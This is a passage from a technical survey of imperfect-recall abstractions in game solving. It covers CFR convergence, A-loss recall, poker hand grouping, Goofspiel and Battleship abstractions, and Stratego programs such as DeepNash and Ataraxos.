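Fu and colleagues' remedy is to label each hand with its current outcome group and the groups it came from, which they call full-recall outcome isomorphism. In Leduc hold'em this separates seven of the nine combinations. Here are the numbers of groups for Texas hold'em, where "lossless" merges only hands that are the same after swapping suits:

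| Round | Lossless | Present and future only | With all earlier groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the flop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The river count drops sharply because no more cards will be dealt that could distinguish one hand from another. On the turn, a hand's record covers its possible groups after each of 46 river cards, but on the river it contains only the hand's wins, ties and losses against 990 opposing hands. A method of this kind can therefore use at most 20,687 river groups for each betting sequence, regardless of available memory.

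To see whether the lost distinctions matter for play, Fu and colleagues built a smaller game, Numeral211 hold'em, with 40 cards, two private cards per player, two public cards dealt one at a time, and three betting rounds. In the last round, the present-and-future grouping has 3,957 groups, the full-recall grouping 51,228, and the lossless grouping 62,020. The researchers solved each abstraction with CFR and measured exploitability in the full game, once with both players abstracted and once with the opponent unabstracted to avoid abstraction pathologies.

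The full-recall grouping came very close to the lossless one, while the present-and-future grouping was clearly more exploitable. The two practical methods, run with about a tenth as many groups as the present-and-future grouping, were more exploitable still. The bound limits only how many hands a method can tell apart. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a finer bound doesn't guarantee better play, so the case for remembering rests on these experiments. But the full-recall grouping had 13 times as many groups in the last round, so the comparison was unequal.

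### Remembering earlier strength at equal size

*KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison at equal size. Full-recall groups are only labels, with no measure of how similar they are, so a program can't merge them sensibly to save memory. KrwEmd replaces the labels with a k-recall winrate feature, which records the probabilities that the hand will lose, tie or win at the end, as estimated in the current round and each of the k rounds before it. In Texas hold'em, this feature still distinguishes about 577 million river groups, 90% of the full-recall number.

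The distance between two hands is a weighted sum of earth mover's distances, one for each round. Changing a loss into a tie counts as 1, and changing it into a win counts as 2. If two hands are identical now but two rounds ago one had a 70% chance of winning and the other 90%, with no ties, the distance for that round is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is multiplied by the round's weight. A standard clustering algorithm uses these distances to form as many groups as computing resources allow.

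In Numeral211 hold'em, Fu and colleagues first gave KrwEmd the same number of groups as the present-and-future grouping, 3,957 in the last round. KrwEmd was less exploitable with all four sets of weights they tried. They then cut the numbers to 225 groups in the second round and 396 in the third, and compared KrwEmd with expected hand strength and the potential-aware method. KrwEmd was again less exploitable with every set of weights. The best set in that test gave the current round a weight of 16, the one before it 4 and the earliest 1, so information from earlier rounds was useful, but less so the older it was.

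When both players were abstracted, Fu and colleagues also saw overfitting, where a strategy adapts to its abstract opponent and plays worse in the full game as a result. The cause is the same as in the coin game.

### Sharing a strategy instead of merging hands

An abstraction that groups hands must treat any two hands as either identical or unrelated. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, give the example of A♠ 9♠ on a flop of 9♥ J♠ Q♠ and A♠ 10♠ on a flop of 10♥ J♠ Q♠. Both hands have a pair and four spades, but the king of spades would give only the second a straight flush. Merging the hands ignores this difference, while separating them means learning two similar strategies independently.

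Their method, Embedding CFR, assigns each hand a set of weights over a fixed number of "advisors", each of which has its own strategy. If a hand has weight 0.7 on an advisor that bets 90% of the time and 0.3 on one that bets 20% of the time, the player bets with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. CFR splits the hand's regrets among the advisors in the same proportions, and regret matching updates each advisor's strategy. The weights come from a small neural network, which Fu and colleagues train to predict the hand's chances of losing, tying and winning in the current round and in every earlier one, so the weights retain some information about earlier rounds. The player also remembers all the betting.

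The Embedding CFR experiments used Numeral211 hold'em, with as many advisors as the other methods had groups, again 225 and 396. Embedding CFR reached a clearly lower exploitability than the three clustering methods, which were expected hand strength, the potential-aware method and KrwEmd. Those three came out about level, which doesn't fit the results of the KrwEmd experiments. Training length may be the reason, since these runs covered about 1.1 billion sampled deals, while the KrwEmd comparison ran for 37 billion iterations. The discrepancy appears to be unresolved, so the advantage of remembering earlier strength at equal memory is less certain than the KrwEmd experiments alone suggest.

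The theory is also limited. Fu and colleagues show that an advisor's regret shrinks if every hand follows that advisor, but they acknowledge that they can't prove convergence when the advisors interact. Even small regrets for all the advisors would not prove convergence, because an advisor's regret is a weighted sum over many hands, and opposite regrets can cancel in that sum as they do in a merged information set.

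### Grouping by expected value

Li and Huang's method, WEVA, runs CFR briefly on the full game, records what each hand earns at every decision point, and groups hands with similar earnings. The ranking of hands by earnings settles long before the strategy does. After ten iterations, the rank correlation with the ranking after 50,000 iterations was above 0.996, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

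Earnings reflect card removal, which a simple chance of winning does not. For example, if the public cards are 7♥ 9♥ Q♥ 3♦ K♣, a player with A♥ 2♠ has a weak hand, but it is good for bluffing because no opponent can hold the highest flush.

Li and Huang tested WEVA on three games in which the private hands are fixed from the start: the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, the same round played on two boards at once with half the pot for each, and an artificial game with random payoffs. Each hand keeps its group until the end, so the player forgets nothing and CFR keeps its guarantee within the abstract game. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of the pot, after 500 warm-up iterations for WEVA:

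| Game | Grouping | 20 groups | 50 groups | 200 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold'em, last round | chance of winning | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.89 |
| | WEVA | 5.02 | 2.44 | 1.43 |
| Two boards | chance of winning | 9.83 | 5.64 | 1.81 |
| | WEVA | 7.62 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| Random payoffs | chance of winning | 31.00 | 27.85 | 16.85 |
| | WEVA | 24.17 | 14.40 | 2.84 |

With only ten warm-up iterations, WEVA was better in most cases, but in ordinary hold'em with 200 groups it was slightly worse than grouping by the chance of winning (2.02 against 1.89). The warm-up needs the full game in memory, so WEVA can't be used on the whole of no-limit hold'em. Li and Huang propose using it on the smaller pieces of the game that a program solves during play.

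### Why poker tolerates forgetting

CFR fails in the two-pick game because the merged histories have opposite best actions, so their regrets cancel. Poker hands of similar current strength mostly have the same best action, so their regrets usually have the same sign. Merging them still weakens play, as the flush in orders A and B shows. The player also remembers all her bets, so she never has to coordinate with a move she has forgotten. In the deadlock game, the opponent knew everything that player 1 had forgotten. In poker, he can react to a flop she has forgotten, but not to her forgotten private cards, which he never saw.

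None of this gives a bound, and some of it depends on features that other games lack. In poker the cards are dealt at random, and any deal can occur with any sequence of bets. A designer can therefore group the hands once and use the same groups throughout the betting. In phantom tic-tac-toe, what a player learns depends on where both players have moved. Li and Huang exclude dark chess from their method because a player has too many possible private positions to list, and Mahjong because players keep receiving private information during play.

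Ordinary poker also has a single scale of hand strength, and sorting hands by a single ranking works much worse without one. In the two-board game, such a ranking with 200 groups left an exploitability of 16.98 thousandths of the pot, nearly 70 times WEVA's 0.25. In the ordinary last round of hold'em, the same kind of ranking was only about 40% worse than WEVA.

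## Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo: forgetting only one's own past actions

In poker, the bets are public and the hidden information comes from the deck. Some games have no deck or dice, and the only hidden information is the moves that players have made. If a designer merges information sets in such a game, a player can forget only her own past actions. Game theorists call this A-loss recall. It makes several hard problems easy, but some small games show that it does not restore CFR's guarantee, contrary to what researchers have claimed.

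### Two bidding games

In imperfect-information Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. A dealer has a separate set of the same cards and turns them over one at a time, from highest to lowest. Each time, both players secretly bid a card from their hands, which they can't use again. The higher bid wins the dealer's card and its points. If the bids tie, the dealer's card is discarded. The players learn who won the round, but not what the opponent bid. "Goofspiel 5" is the version with N = 5.

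In imperfect-information Oshi-Zumo, a fighter starts in the middle of a row of 2K + 1 squares, and each player has N coins. In each round, both players secretly bid zero or more coins, and the higher bidder pushes the fighter towards the other player's edge. The game ends when the fighter reaches an edge, when both players run out of coins, or after N rounds. The payoff depends on how far the fighter has moved.

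In both games, the public state is the list of round results. Suppose player 1 wins the first round of Goofspiel 4 and loses the second. Her two bids, in order, must have been (2,1), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (4,1), (4,2) or (4,3), so this public state contains seven of her information sets. The largest public state has 30 information sets per player in Goofspiel 5 and 168 in Goofspiel 6.

A designer might merge the bid sequences 2,3 and 3,2 because both leave player 1 with cards 1 and 4, but this discards information about player 2's hand. If she won with the 2 and then lost with the 3, player 2 must have bid the 1 and then the 4, so he now holds the 2 and the 3. If she instead won with the 3 and then lost with the 2, he may hold any of four different hands.

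This also means the abstraction is not well-formed. After 2,3 the opponent can have made only one sequence of bids, but after 3,2 he can have made four, so the endings can't be matched one-to-one.

### Learning an abstraction from play

Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, wanted a program that searches ahead during play in games like these. The search has to cover the whole public state, not only the histories in the program's own information set, because the opponent doesn't know which information set that is and his best strategy depends on all the possible ones. In the largest games they tested, some public states are consistent with more than 10¹⁸ situations.

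Their program, LAMIR, replaces each public state with at most L *abstract* information sets per player. It learns these from complete records of simulated games, without using the rules explicitly. Several neural networks share the work:

- One network takes a public state and produces the L abstract information sets for a player.
- Another takes a player's real information set and picks the abstract set that represents it.
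- A third takes one abstract set for each player and a pair of actions. It predicts the next two abstract sets, the reward, and whether the game is over.
- A fourth predicts which actions are legal at an abstract set.

LAMIR uses clustering to decide which information sets to merge. It describes each real information set by a list of numbers κ, which encode features such as the legal actions, and it predicts a similar list for each abstract set. Whenever training visits a real information set, all L abstract lists move towards its κ, the nearest ones most strongly. The weight of each abstract set is proportional to exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between its list and κ, and a larger γ gives the nearest sets a greater share of the weight. With γ = 1 and two abstract sets at squared distances of 0.25 and 1, the weights are about 0.68 and 0.32. During play, a real information set always uses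 only the abstract set to which the second network assigns the highest probability.

When L was larger than the number of real information sets, several abstract sets sometimes came to represent the same real one. The third network could then give them different continuations, which revealed information the player should not have. Kubíček and Lisý fixed this by pushing apart abstract sets that came too close together, moving only the nearest one when it was already very near, and adding a little noise to the data.

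To choose a move, LAMIR builds a tree that looks one round ahead and runs 1,000 iterations of CFR+ on it. At the end of the round, each player chooses among ten variants of a learned strategy for the rest of the game, and another network predicts the result for each pair of variants. The tree has at most L² × A² × 10² endings, where A is the number of actions. With L = 20 and 15 cards, the maximum is nine million.

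The learned strategy comes from Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a training method that also produced a Stratego program that plays at human expert level. RNaD on its own does no search during play, so it served as the baseline in the experiments.

### What the experiments found

In the small games, Goofspiel 5 and an Oshi-Zumo game with K = 3 and N = 5, Kubíček and Lisý could compute exploitability exactly. They trained LAMIR with ten random seeds for 100,000 games each and tried three versions of κ: the legal actions alone, the legal actions plus the RNaD strategy, and those two plus the player's past actions. With enough abstract sets, all three versions were less exploitable than the RNaD strategy trained alongside them.

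LAMIR gave every information set of Goofspiel 5 its own abstract set when κ included past actions and L = 30, but it was still slightly exploitable, mainly because of errors in the predicted rewards. In Oshi-Zumo, five abstract sets were enough to represent the game perfectly when κ contained only the legal actions. Kubíček and Lisý count 625 information sets in the game's largest public state. A player's legal bids show how many coins she has left, and the order in which she spent the others seems not to matter.

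Clustering by the RNaD strategy alone did worse in Goofspiel 5 than RNaD itself, partly because the strategy the clusters were based on kept changing during training.

In another experiment, without neural networks, Kubíček and Lisý clustered the real information sets with a standard algorithm, merged each cluster, ran CFR on the merged game, and measured exploitability in the original. Strategies worsened gradually as L shrank. Raising L above 10 in Goofspiel 5, or above 20 in Goofspiel 6, helped only slightly. These thresholds equal the largest number of different hands a player can hold after a given number of rounds (two cards out of five, or three out of six). This suggests that a player's remaining cards matter much more than the order of her bids. The order still matters somewhat, because clustering by legal actions, which separates hands but ignores order, did not give the best abstraction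 in the larger games.

For the large games, Kubíček and Lisý set L to 20 and trained for three million games. They then played three trained copies of LAMIR against six of RNaD, for more than 100,000 matches. LAMIR's win rates were:

| Clustering by | Goofspiel 10 | Goofspiel 13 | Goofspiel 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| RNaD strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

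An earlier search program, SePoT, won only 52% of its games against RNaD in Goofspiel 13. It searches only when the part of the game ahead is small enough, which probably almost never happens in Goofspiel 13.

The error bars on LAMIR's win rates are below 0.4 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce over 100,000 matches. We therefore can't infer much from them about how much the results would change with new training runs, which matters because the legal-action results vary so much from game to game. Win rates also measure strength against one opponent, so a strategy that wins 80% of its games against RNaD could still lose badly to an opponent who knows the strategy.

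With L = 20, the abstraction in these games is very coarse. After seven rounds of Goofspiel 15, a player may hold any of 6,435 hands, so most abstract sets group different hands together. Strictly, an information set cannot contain different hands, because the player could identify her hand from the available actions. LAMIR avoids this problem by predicting a single list of legal cards for each abstract set.

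### The definition of A-loss recall

Label every action with the information set where the player takes it, so that "pass with the 2" and "pass with the 3" are different actions. For a history h, let seq(h) be the ordered list of the player's own actions on the way to h. Bošanský and colleagues, following work by Kaneko and Kline from 1995, define a player to have A-loss recall if every two histories h and h′ in the same information set meet one of these conditions:

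1. seq(h) = seq(h′).
2. There is an information set at which the player has two different actions a and a′, such that a is in seq(h) and a′ is in seq(h′).

Perfect recall requires the first condition everywhere. The second condition allows a player to forget which action she took at an earlier point and anything that followed from it.

In the two-pick game, player 1 has A-loss recall because her second information set contains the histories "L" and "R", which are different actions at her first information set. In the deadlock game she lacks it because her last information set contains "continue with {a, b}" and "continue with {d, e}", which she chose at two different information sets. Chance put her in one of the two, and she has forgotten which. The player in Kuhn poker who forgets her card after passing also lacks A-loss recall. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) summarize the difference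 by saying that a player with A-loss recall always remembers what she has learned from chance.

In Goofspiel, every abstraction that merges information sets only within a public state gives the players A-loss recall. To prove this, we consider two histories in the same merged set of player 1. They belong to the same public state, so every round had the same result in both.

- If all her bids were the same, then she went through the same information sets and took the same actions, so the first condition holds.
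- If not, look at the first round in which her bids differ. Before that round she had made the same bids and seen the same results, so she was at the same information set in both histories. There she chose two different actions, so the second condition holds.

The same proof works for Oshi-Zumo.

Kubíček and Lisý give a general condition for their abstractions to have A-loss recall. Public observations must depend only on earlier public information and the current round's actions. They write that Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo meet this condition, but Battleship, dark chess and Stratego do not.

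The proof above relies on a player learning nothing in private except her own actions, which Kubíček and Lisý's condition does not guarantee. For example, suppose the opponent makes a move that only player 1 sees, and nothing is ever public. Their condition holds, but if player 1 later forgets the move, she does not have A-loss recall. Conversely, a game can violate their condition and still have A-loss abstractions. Oshi-Zumo violates it in one small way, since the game ends when both players run out of coins, which depends on secret bids from earlier rounds.

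Their condition does matter for the learned model. LAMIR predicts the next public state from two abstract information sets and the players' current actions. If the next public result depended on an earlier secret action that the abstraction does not distinguish, no single prediction would be right for every history in the abstract information set.

### What A-loss recall makes easy

Bošanský and colleagues show that a player with A-loss recall can calculate her best reply to a fixed opponent strategy as if she forgot nothing. They split each merged information set into the largest possible groups of histories with the same seq(h), which gives the *coarsest perfect-recall refinement* of the game. In the refinement, she can work backwards from the end of the game and choose the best action at each information set. The resulting plan is also a best reply in the game with A-loss recall.

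The plan works because it never randomizes her actions. If two histories in a merged set have different lists of her actions, they contain different actions from the same earlier information set. Her plan prescribes only one of those actions, so it can never lead to both histories. Whenever she reaches a merged set, she can use the plan to work out which actions she has forgotten.

That is why player 1 needs no memory in the two-pick game when she knows player 2's strategy. But in the deadlock game, against the strategy player 2 settles on, player 1's best plan with perfect memory is to choose l after {a, b} and r after {d, e}. Chance decides which group comes up, so if she forgets which group it was, she cannot deduce it from her plan.

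A player with A-loss recall therefore needs her memory only when she randomises. This makes several problems easier, though not all of them. Gimbert and colleagues list what is known for games without absentmindedness:

| Problem | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Best strategy for a single player with A-loss recall | polynomial time |
| Best strategy for a single player with other imperfect recall | NP-hard |
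| Best guarantee for a player with perfect recall against an opponent with A-loss recall | polynomial time |
| Best guarantee for a player with A-loss recall against an opponent with perfect recall | NP-hard |

The last problem is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is smaller than a given number, which no one knows how to do in polynomial time. Square roots appear because the best strategy may need irrational probabilities. For example, the best strategy in Koller and Megiddo's game uses the probability (5 + √5)/10, and the player has A-loss recall because she forgets only her own first pick.

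The opponent's memory also affects the size of the linear program that the branch-and-bound search by Bošanský and colleagues repeatedly solves. If the opponent has A-loss recall, the program grows only polynomially with the size of the game, because its constraints can represent his best reply one decision at a time. If he forgets in other ways, the program needs a separate constraint for each of his complete plans, and the number of plans may be exponential.

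### Turning other games into A-loss games

Gimbert and colleagues enlarge the class of easy games by reordering a player's decisions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are a team, which the theory treats as a single forgetful player. A fair three-sided die shows 0, 1 or 2. Alice learns only whether it shows 2, then picks heads or tails. Bob picks heads or tails without learning anything. They win 1 if the die shows 0 or 2 and their picks match, or if it shows 1 and their picks differ.

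The team does not have A-loss recall, because Alice learned something about the die and the team has forgotten it by the time Bob picks. But suppose Bob picks first. Alice then learns whether the die shows 2, and all the team has forgotten is Bob's pick, which was its own action. Bob and Alice never saw each other's picks anyway, so the change of order makes no difference to what they can achieve. If Bob picks heads with probability b, and Alice picks heads with probability q when the die shows 2, the team wins with probability

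1/3 + 1/3 × (qb + (1 − q)(1 − b))

in either order. (If the die shows 0 or 1, they win half the time whatever they do.) The best they can achieve is 2/3, by always making matching picks after a 2.

Gimbert and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds such a rearrangement whenever one exists. For other games, they let the player make some decisions in advance, including ones that may turn out to be irrelevant. They prove that this can turn every game without absentmindedness into an equivalent A-loss game. But for some games of size about n², the smallest equivalent A-loss game this method can produce has size at least about 2ⁿ. This growth is expected because one-player A-loss games are easy to solve, while solving one-player games with imperfect recall is NP-hard in general.

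### Does CFR converge under A-loss recall?

Kubíček and Lisý write that CFR's convergence "has been shown for subclasses such as A-loss recall games", citing a 2020 journal article by Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský. In a 2018 preprint on constructing imperfect-recall abstractions, the same three researchers present two algorithms, one based on CFR+, that start from a forgetful abstraction and split its merged information sets wherever the merging causes errors. They prove that both algorithms approach an equilibrium of the original game, whatever the starting abstraction.

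Neither theorem is about A-loss recall or shows that CFR converges if the merged sets stay merged. The proof for the CFR+ version allows arbitrarily bad results until the algorithm has made the necessary splits.

The two-pick game is a counterexample to the general claim, so the claim cannot be proved another way. Player 1 has A-loss recall and player 2 has perfect recall, yet CFR never leaves its starting point. The related game by Bošanský and colleagues, which they describe as an A-loss game, is also a counterexample, because CFR can end up arbitrarily far below the best guarantee.

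Neither of these games has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies, but CFR can also fail to converge on A-loss games that do have one, as a rearrangement of the deadlock game shows. Player 1 now chooses l or r secretly at the start, before chance draws the letter. She then forgets her choice, learns the group, and passes or continues. Player 2 sees the letter but not her choice, as before. Every pair of strategies earns the same as in the original game, and both players always passing is still an equilibrium. But player 1 now forgets only her own action, so she has A-loss recall.

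CFR gets stuck here as it did in the original game. Player 2 learns the same replies, and player 1 learns to pass with both groups. The regrets of her early choice stay at zero because the letters that favour l and those that favour r balance while she still continues, and the choice no longer affects the result once she always passes. Her average regret therefore approaches (1 − ξ)/4, as before.

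Lanctot and colleagues also tested four abstractions of a larger game, phantom tic-tac-toe. In all four, a player forgets only some of the order of her attempts, never their results. If two histories are in the same merged set, she made the same attempts with the same results up to the first attempt that differs, since a square on which she failed can never become hers. At that point she was at the same information set in both histories and chose different squares, so all four abstractions have A-loss recall. But CFR's regret approached zero in only one of them and leveled off in the other three.

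That regret was measured against a player who remembers everything. Under A-loss recall, such a player can do no better against a given opponent than a forgetful one, so the remaining regret also existed in the game with imperfect recall. CFR failed to minimise it, at least within the experiment's 10,000 iterations.

The theory of best replies also shows where a convergence proof for CFR fails. Since memory doesn't improve the best reply, a player's total regret is the same in an A-loss game as in its coarsest perfect-recall refinement. In the refinement, the inequality of Zinkevich and colleagues bounds the total regret by the sum of the largest positive regrets at the *split* information sets. But CFR reduces the regrets at the *merged* sets, where, even with A-loss recall, a positive regret from one group of histories can cancel a negative one from another.

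The Goofspiel experiments fit this explanation. Clustering by legal actions or by strategy merges situations in which the player holds similar cards or would play similarly, so the regrets in those situations probably tend to have the same sign. The results are a reason to expect CFR to work well with such clusters, but they don't guarantee it.

### A-loss games and well-formed games

The guarantee for well-formed games comes from the proportional regrets at the merged sets and does not require A-loss recall. Abstracted die-roll poker is well-formed but lacks A-loss recall. A player with a sum of 6 may have checked in the first round with a 1 or with a 4. These checks are actions at different information sets, and she has forgotten the die roll that determined which one she reached. Forgetting it is harmless because the first roll no longer affects the payoffs or gives her any information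 about the opponent.

Goofspiel with a forgotten bidding order is the reverse case. The player forgets only her own actions, but they would have told her something about the opponent's cards. The games discussed so far include every combination:

| Game and what the player forgets | A-loss recall | Well-formed | CFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, order of failures within a turn | yes | yes | regret as in the full game |
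| Die-roll poker, first roll | no | yes | same strategies as in the full game |
| Two-pick game, first pick | yes | no | stuck below the best guarantee |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, all order | yes | no | regret levels off above zero |
| Goofspiel, order of bids | yes | no | good strategies in small games, no guarantee |
| Deadlock game, group of the letter | no | no | regret never goes to zero |
| Texas hold'em, earlier hand groups | no | no | strong play, no guarantee |

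## Battleship and Stratego: a hidden set-up that public results reveal

In Goofspiel, the result of a round depends on the bids the players have just made. In Battleship and Stratego, each player secretly arranges ships or pieces before play begins, and the opponent's shots and attacks gradually reveal the arrangement. Kubíček and Lisý, who built the abstraction-learning program LAMIR, write that neither Battleship nor Stratego meets the condition under which their abstractions have A-loss recall, where a player forgets only her own past actions. On a four-cell Battleship board, their condition does fail, but the formal definition of A-loss recall still seems to hold.

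### Battleship on four cells

Each player has a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and secretly places a ship on two neighbouring cells. The possible placements are 12, 23 and 34. The players take turns firing, starting with player 1. To fire, a player names a cell in the other's row, and a referee announces "hit" or "miss". The first player to hit both cells of the other's ship wins 1, and the other loses 1.

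Shots and answers are public, so a player's information set consists of her own placement and the public record. Before the first shot, the public state contains three information sets for each player. The usual game, with five ships on a ten-by-ten board, has fewer than 120 × 140 × 160 × 160 × 180 placements, or about 77 billion, because ships can't overlap. A program that has to consider all of them would need to merge many of them.

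If an abstraction merges 12 with 34 at player 1's first shot, she knows only whether her ship is in the middle or at an end. The two placements are mirror images, so a program that groups situations by how a player should act could easily merge them. LAMIR's other method, grouping by legal actions, would merge all three placements, because the cells she may fire at don't depend on where her own ship is.

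Player 2 then fires at cell 1. He hits if her ship is at 12 and misses if it is at 34, so the public result depends on something she has forgotten. Any other shot would also reveal which placement she chose, because each cell belongs to exactly one of them.

### What the shot does to the learned model

Kubíček and Lisý's condition fails here, because the public answer depends on a secret action from the start of the game.

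LAMIR's transition network predicts a single outcome for a shot at cell 1 from the merged placements, either a hit or a miss, so it will be wrong for one of the two placements.

Suppose the network always answers as if the ship were at 34, while player 1 uses 12 and 34 equally often and never 23. In the real game, player 2 learns where the ship is from his first shot. He needs two shots if it hits and three if it misses, for an average of 2.5. In the model, the ship is always at 34, so he needs only two.

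A network that drew the answer at random would not fully solve this, because the right probability of a hit is the share of games in which player 1 chooses 12 over 34, and that share changes while the program is still computing her strategy. LAMIR's network also doesn't model random events, which Kubíček and Lisý leave for future work. In their appendix, they use the condition to simplify the network. The network first predicts the next public state and then each player's abstract information set within it, which works because private information doesn't affect the next public state in the games they tested.

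### Why the merged sets are not well-formed

The merged game also breaks the well-formed condition that the opponent's sequence be the same in matched endings. If player 2 fires at cell 1, his next move follows a hit in one case and a miss in the other, so the endings after a hit at cell 1 have no partners among the endings for 34. Pairing them with the endings after a hit at cell 4 would preserve the mirror symmetry, but player 2 would have fired at a different cell.

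The condition on player 1's own future also fails. Once player 2 has fired, 12 and 34 belong to different public states, so player 1 remembers where her ship is.

A Battleship player who forgets where she placed her own ship loses no information about where her opponent's ship is, given the public record. Each answer depends on only one player's ship, so the probability of a history is the product of two factors, one for her placement and shots and one for his. She loses only knowledge of her own danger, such as whether a shot at a particular cell would sink her. The mismatch is therefore only in the future, whereas in Goofspiel it is in the past, because a player's forgotten bids would have given her information about her opponent's hand.

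### Applying the definition of A-loss recall

A-loss recall requires two merged histories to contain either the same list of the player's own actions or different actions from one information set.

Player 1 starts by placing her ship, at a single information set. The histories in the merged set contain "place 12" and "place 34", two different actions at that information set, so the definition holds. It also holds for any other merge within a public state. If two histories have different placements, the same argument applies. If they have the same placement, her shots are also the same, because shots are public.

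The definition can fail if chance places the ships. Merging 12 with 34 at player 1's first shot would still not harm her recall, because she would never have acted on the difference. But suppose she knows her placement when she first fires, player 2 then fires at cell 4 and misses, and by her second shot she can't tell 12 from 23. Chance decided which of two information sets she was in when she fired her first shot, so neither part of the definition applies.

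It can also fail if she forgets the public record. Suppose she fires at cell 2, learns whether she hit, fires at cell 1 and misses, and then forgets the result at cell 2. She took her second shot at one of two information sets, depending on the position of player 2's ship.

| What player 1 forgets | If she places her ship | If chance places it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 or 34, before her first shot | A-loss recall | perfect recall |
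| 12 or 23, after her first shot | A-loss recall | not A-loss recall |
| The order of her own shots, but no answers | A-loss recall | A-loss recall |
| Whether a shot hit, after she has fired again | not A-loss recall | not A-loss recall |

Like Oshi-Zumo, Battleship seems to violate Kubíček and Lisý's condition and still have A-loss abstractions. They present the condition only as sufficient and don't prove that Battleship's abstractions lack A-loss recall. They may have a different game in mind. The analysis above applies the definition to the original game tree, where the ship has a definite position even if player 1 has forgotten it. LAMIR solves a new tree built from abstract information sets, in which 12 and 34 become a single position and nothing determines whether a shot hits. This is a guess at their reasoning, and the classification is debatable.

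### A merge that happens to be harmless

A-loss recall doesn't guarantee that CFR converges, but it helps to show whether an equilibrium exists. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives an exact test for two-player games without absentmindedness. The test uses the coarsest perfect-recall refinement, which splits the merged information sets just enough to undo the forgetting. The A-loss recall game has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies if and only if this refinement has one in which players act the same way at sets that were merged together.

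For four-cell Battleship with 12 and 34 merged, the refinement is the full game, and its symmetry gives the required equilibrium. If player 1 has an equilibrium strategy, its mirror image is also an equilibrium strategy. The mirror image swaps ship position 12 with 34, and shots at cells 1 and 2 with shots at 4 and 3. Because the game is zero-sum, an even mixture of the two strategies is an equilibrium strategy too. In this mixture, her first shot has the same probabilities whether her ship is at 12 or 34. The merged game therefore has an equilibrium, and she loses nothing by forgetting.

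CFR finds this equilibrium too. If it starts with every action equally likely, both players' strategies keep the mirror symmetry in every iteration, so the regrets at 12 and 34 are equal. As in die-roll poker, CFR therefore produces the same strategies as on the full game. The merged game isn't well-formed, so the conditions for well-formed games are sufficient for this result but not necessary.

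The argument relies on an exact symmetry, and no such symmetry relates 12 to 23. On a full-sized board, the first few shots also destroy most of the symmetry between placements.

### Stratego's set-ups

Stratego is a war game on a ten-by-ten board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest her, then the players take turns moving one piece. If a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both ranks and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board (both do if the ranks are equal). A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent with no legal moves. Bombs and the Flag can't move.

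The number of set-ups is 40! divided by the number of ways to rearrange identical pieces:

40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

The 8! accounts for the eight Scouts, the 6! for the six Bombs, and so on. Before the first move, the public state therefore contains 1.4 × 10³³ information sets for each player and about 2 × 10⁶⁶ histories. In Texas hold'em, a player has only 1,326 possible private hands. If LAMIR used 20 abstract information sets per public state, as in its largest Goofspiel experiments, each abstract set would represent about 7 × 10³¹ set-ups on average.

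Play reduces the number of possible set-ups slowly. A piece's first move shows that it isn't a Bomb or the Flag, which leaves 33/40 of the set-ups. If a battle then reveals that a piece that hasn't moved is a Scout, one fifth of the remaining set-ups are consistent with that. If the piece is the Marshal, the highest rank, one in 40 are. Even after battles have revealed all eight Scouts and two Miners, about 4 × 10²³ set-ups remain, ignoring information from other moves.

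A battle in Stratego creates the same problem for an abstraction as a shot in Battleship. Suppose two merged set-ups differ only in that a Sergeant and a Captain are swapped. An enemy Lieutenant that attacks one of their squares beats the Sergeant but loses to the Captain, so a model that treats the set-ups as one can't predict which piece will survive. Stratego also has a problem that Battleship lacks, because a player's legal moves depend on her set-up.

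The argument for A-loss recall also applies here because a player chooses her own set-up and everything after that is public. If two merged histories in the same public state have different set-ups, she made different choices at the same information set. This is true even if she places her pieces one at a time, because the first placements that differ are made at the same information set.

The classification again depends on how one describes the game. A program might use one component to choose set-ups and another to play the moves. To the second component, the set-up is like a hand of cards dealt at random. If that component forgot part of the set-up between moves, it would not have A-loss recall.

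### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

The best-known early success in Stratego was DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in 2022. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a single neural network with separate outputs for the set-up, the piece to move and where to move it. DeepMind trained it with Regularized Nash Dynamics, LAMIR's baseline, and it did not search during play. DeepNash reached the top three on the online platform Gravon. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer predicted it would do very well at the World Championship.

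At the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and introduces a stronger program, Ataraxos. In a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

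Ataraxos has three main parts. One network chooses set-ups and another chooses moves, and both learn by self-play. A third network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns from games between the finished versions of the other two, where the identities of the hidden pieces are known.

### What Ataraxos remembers

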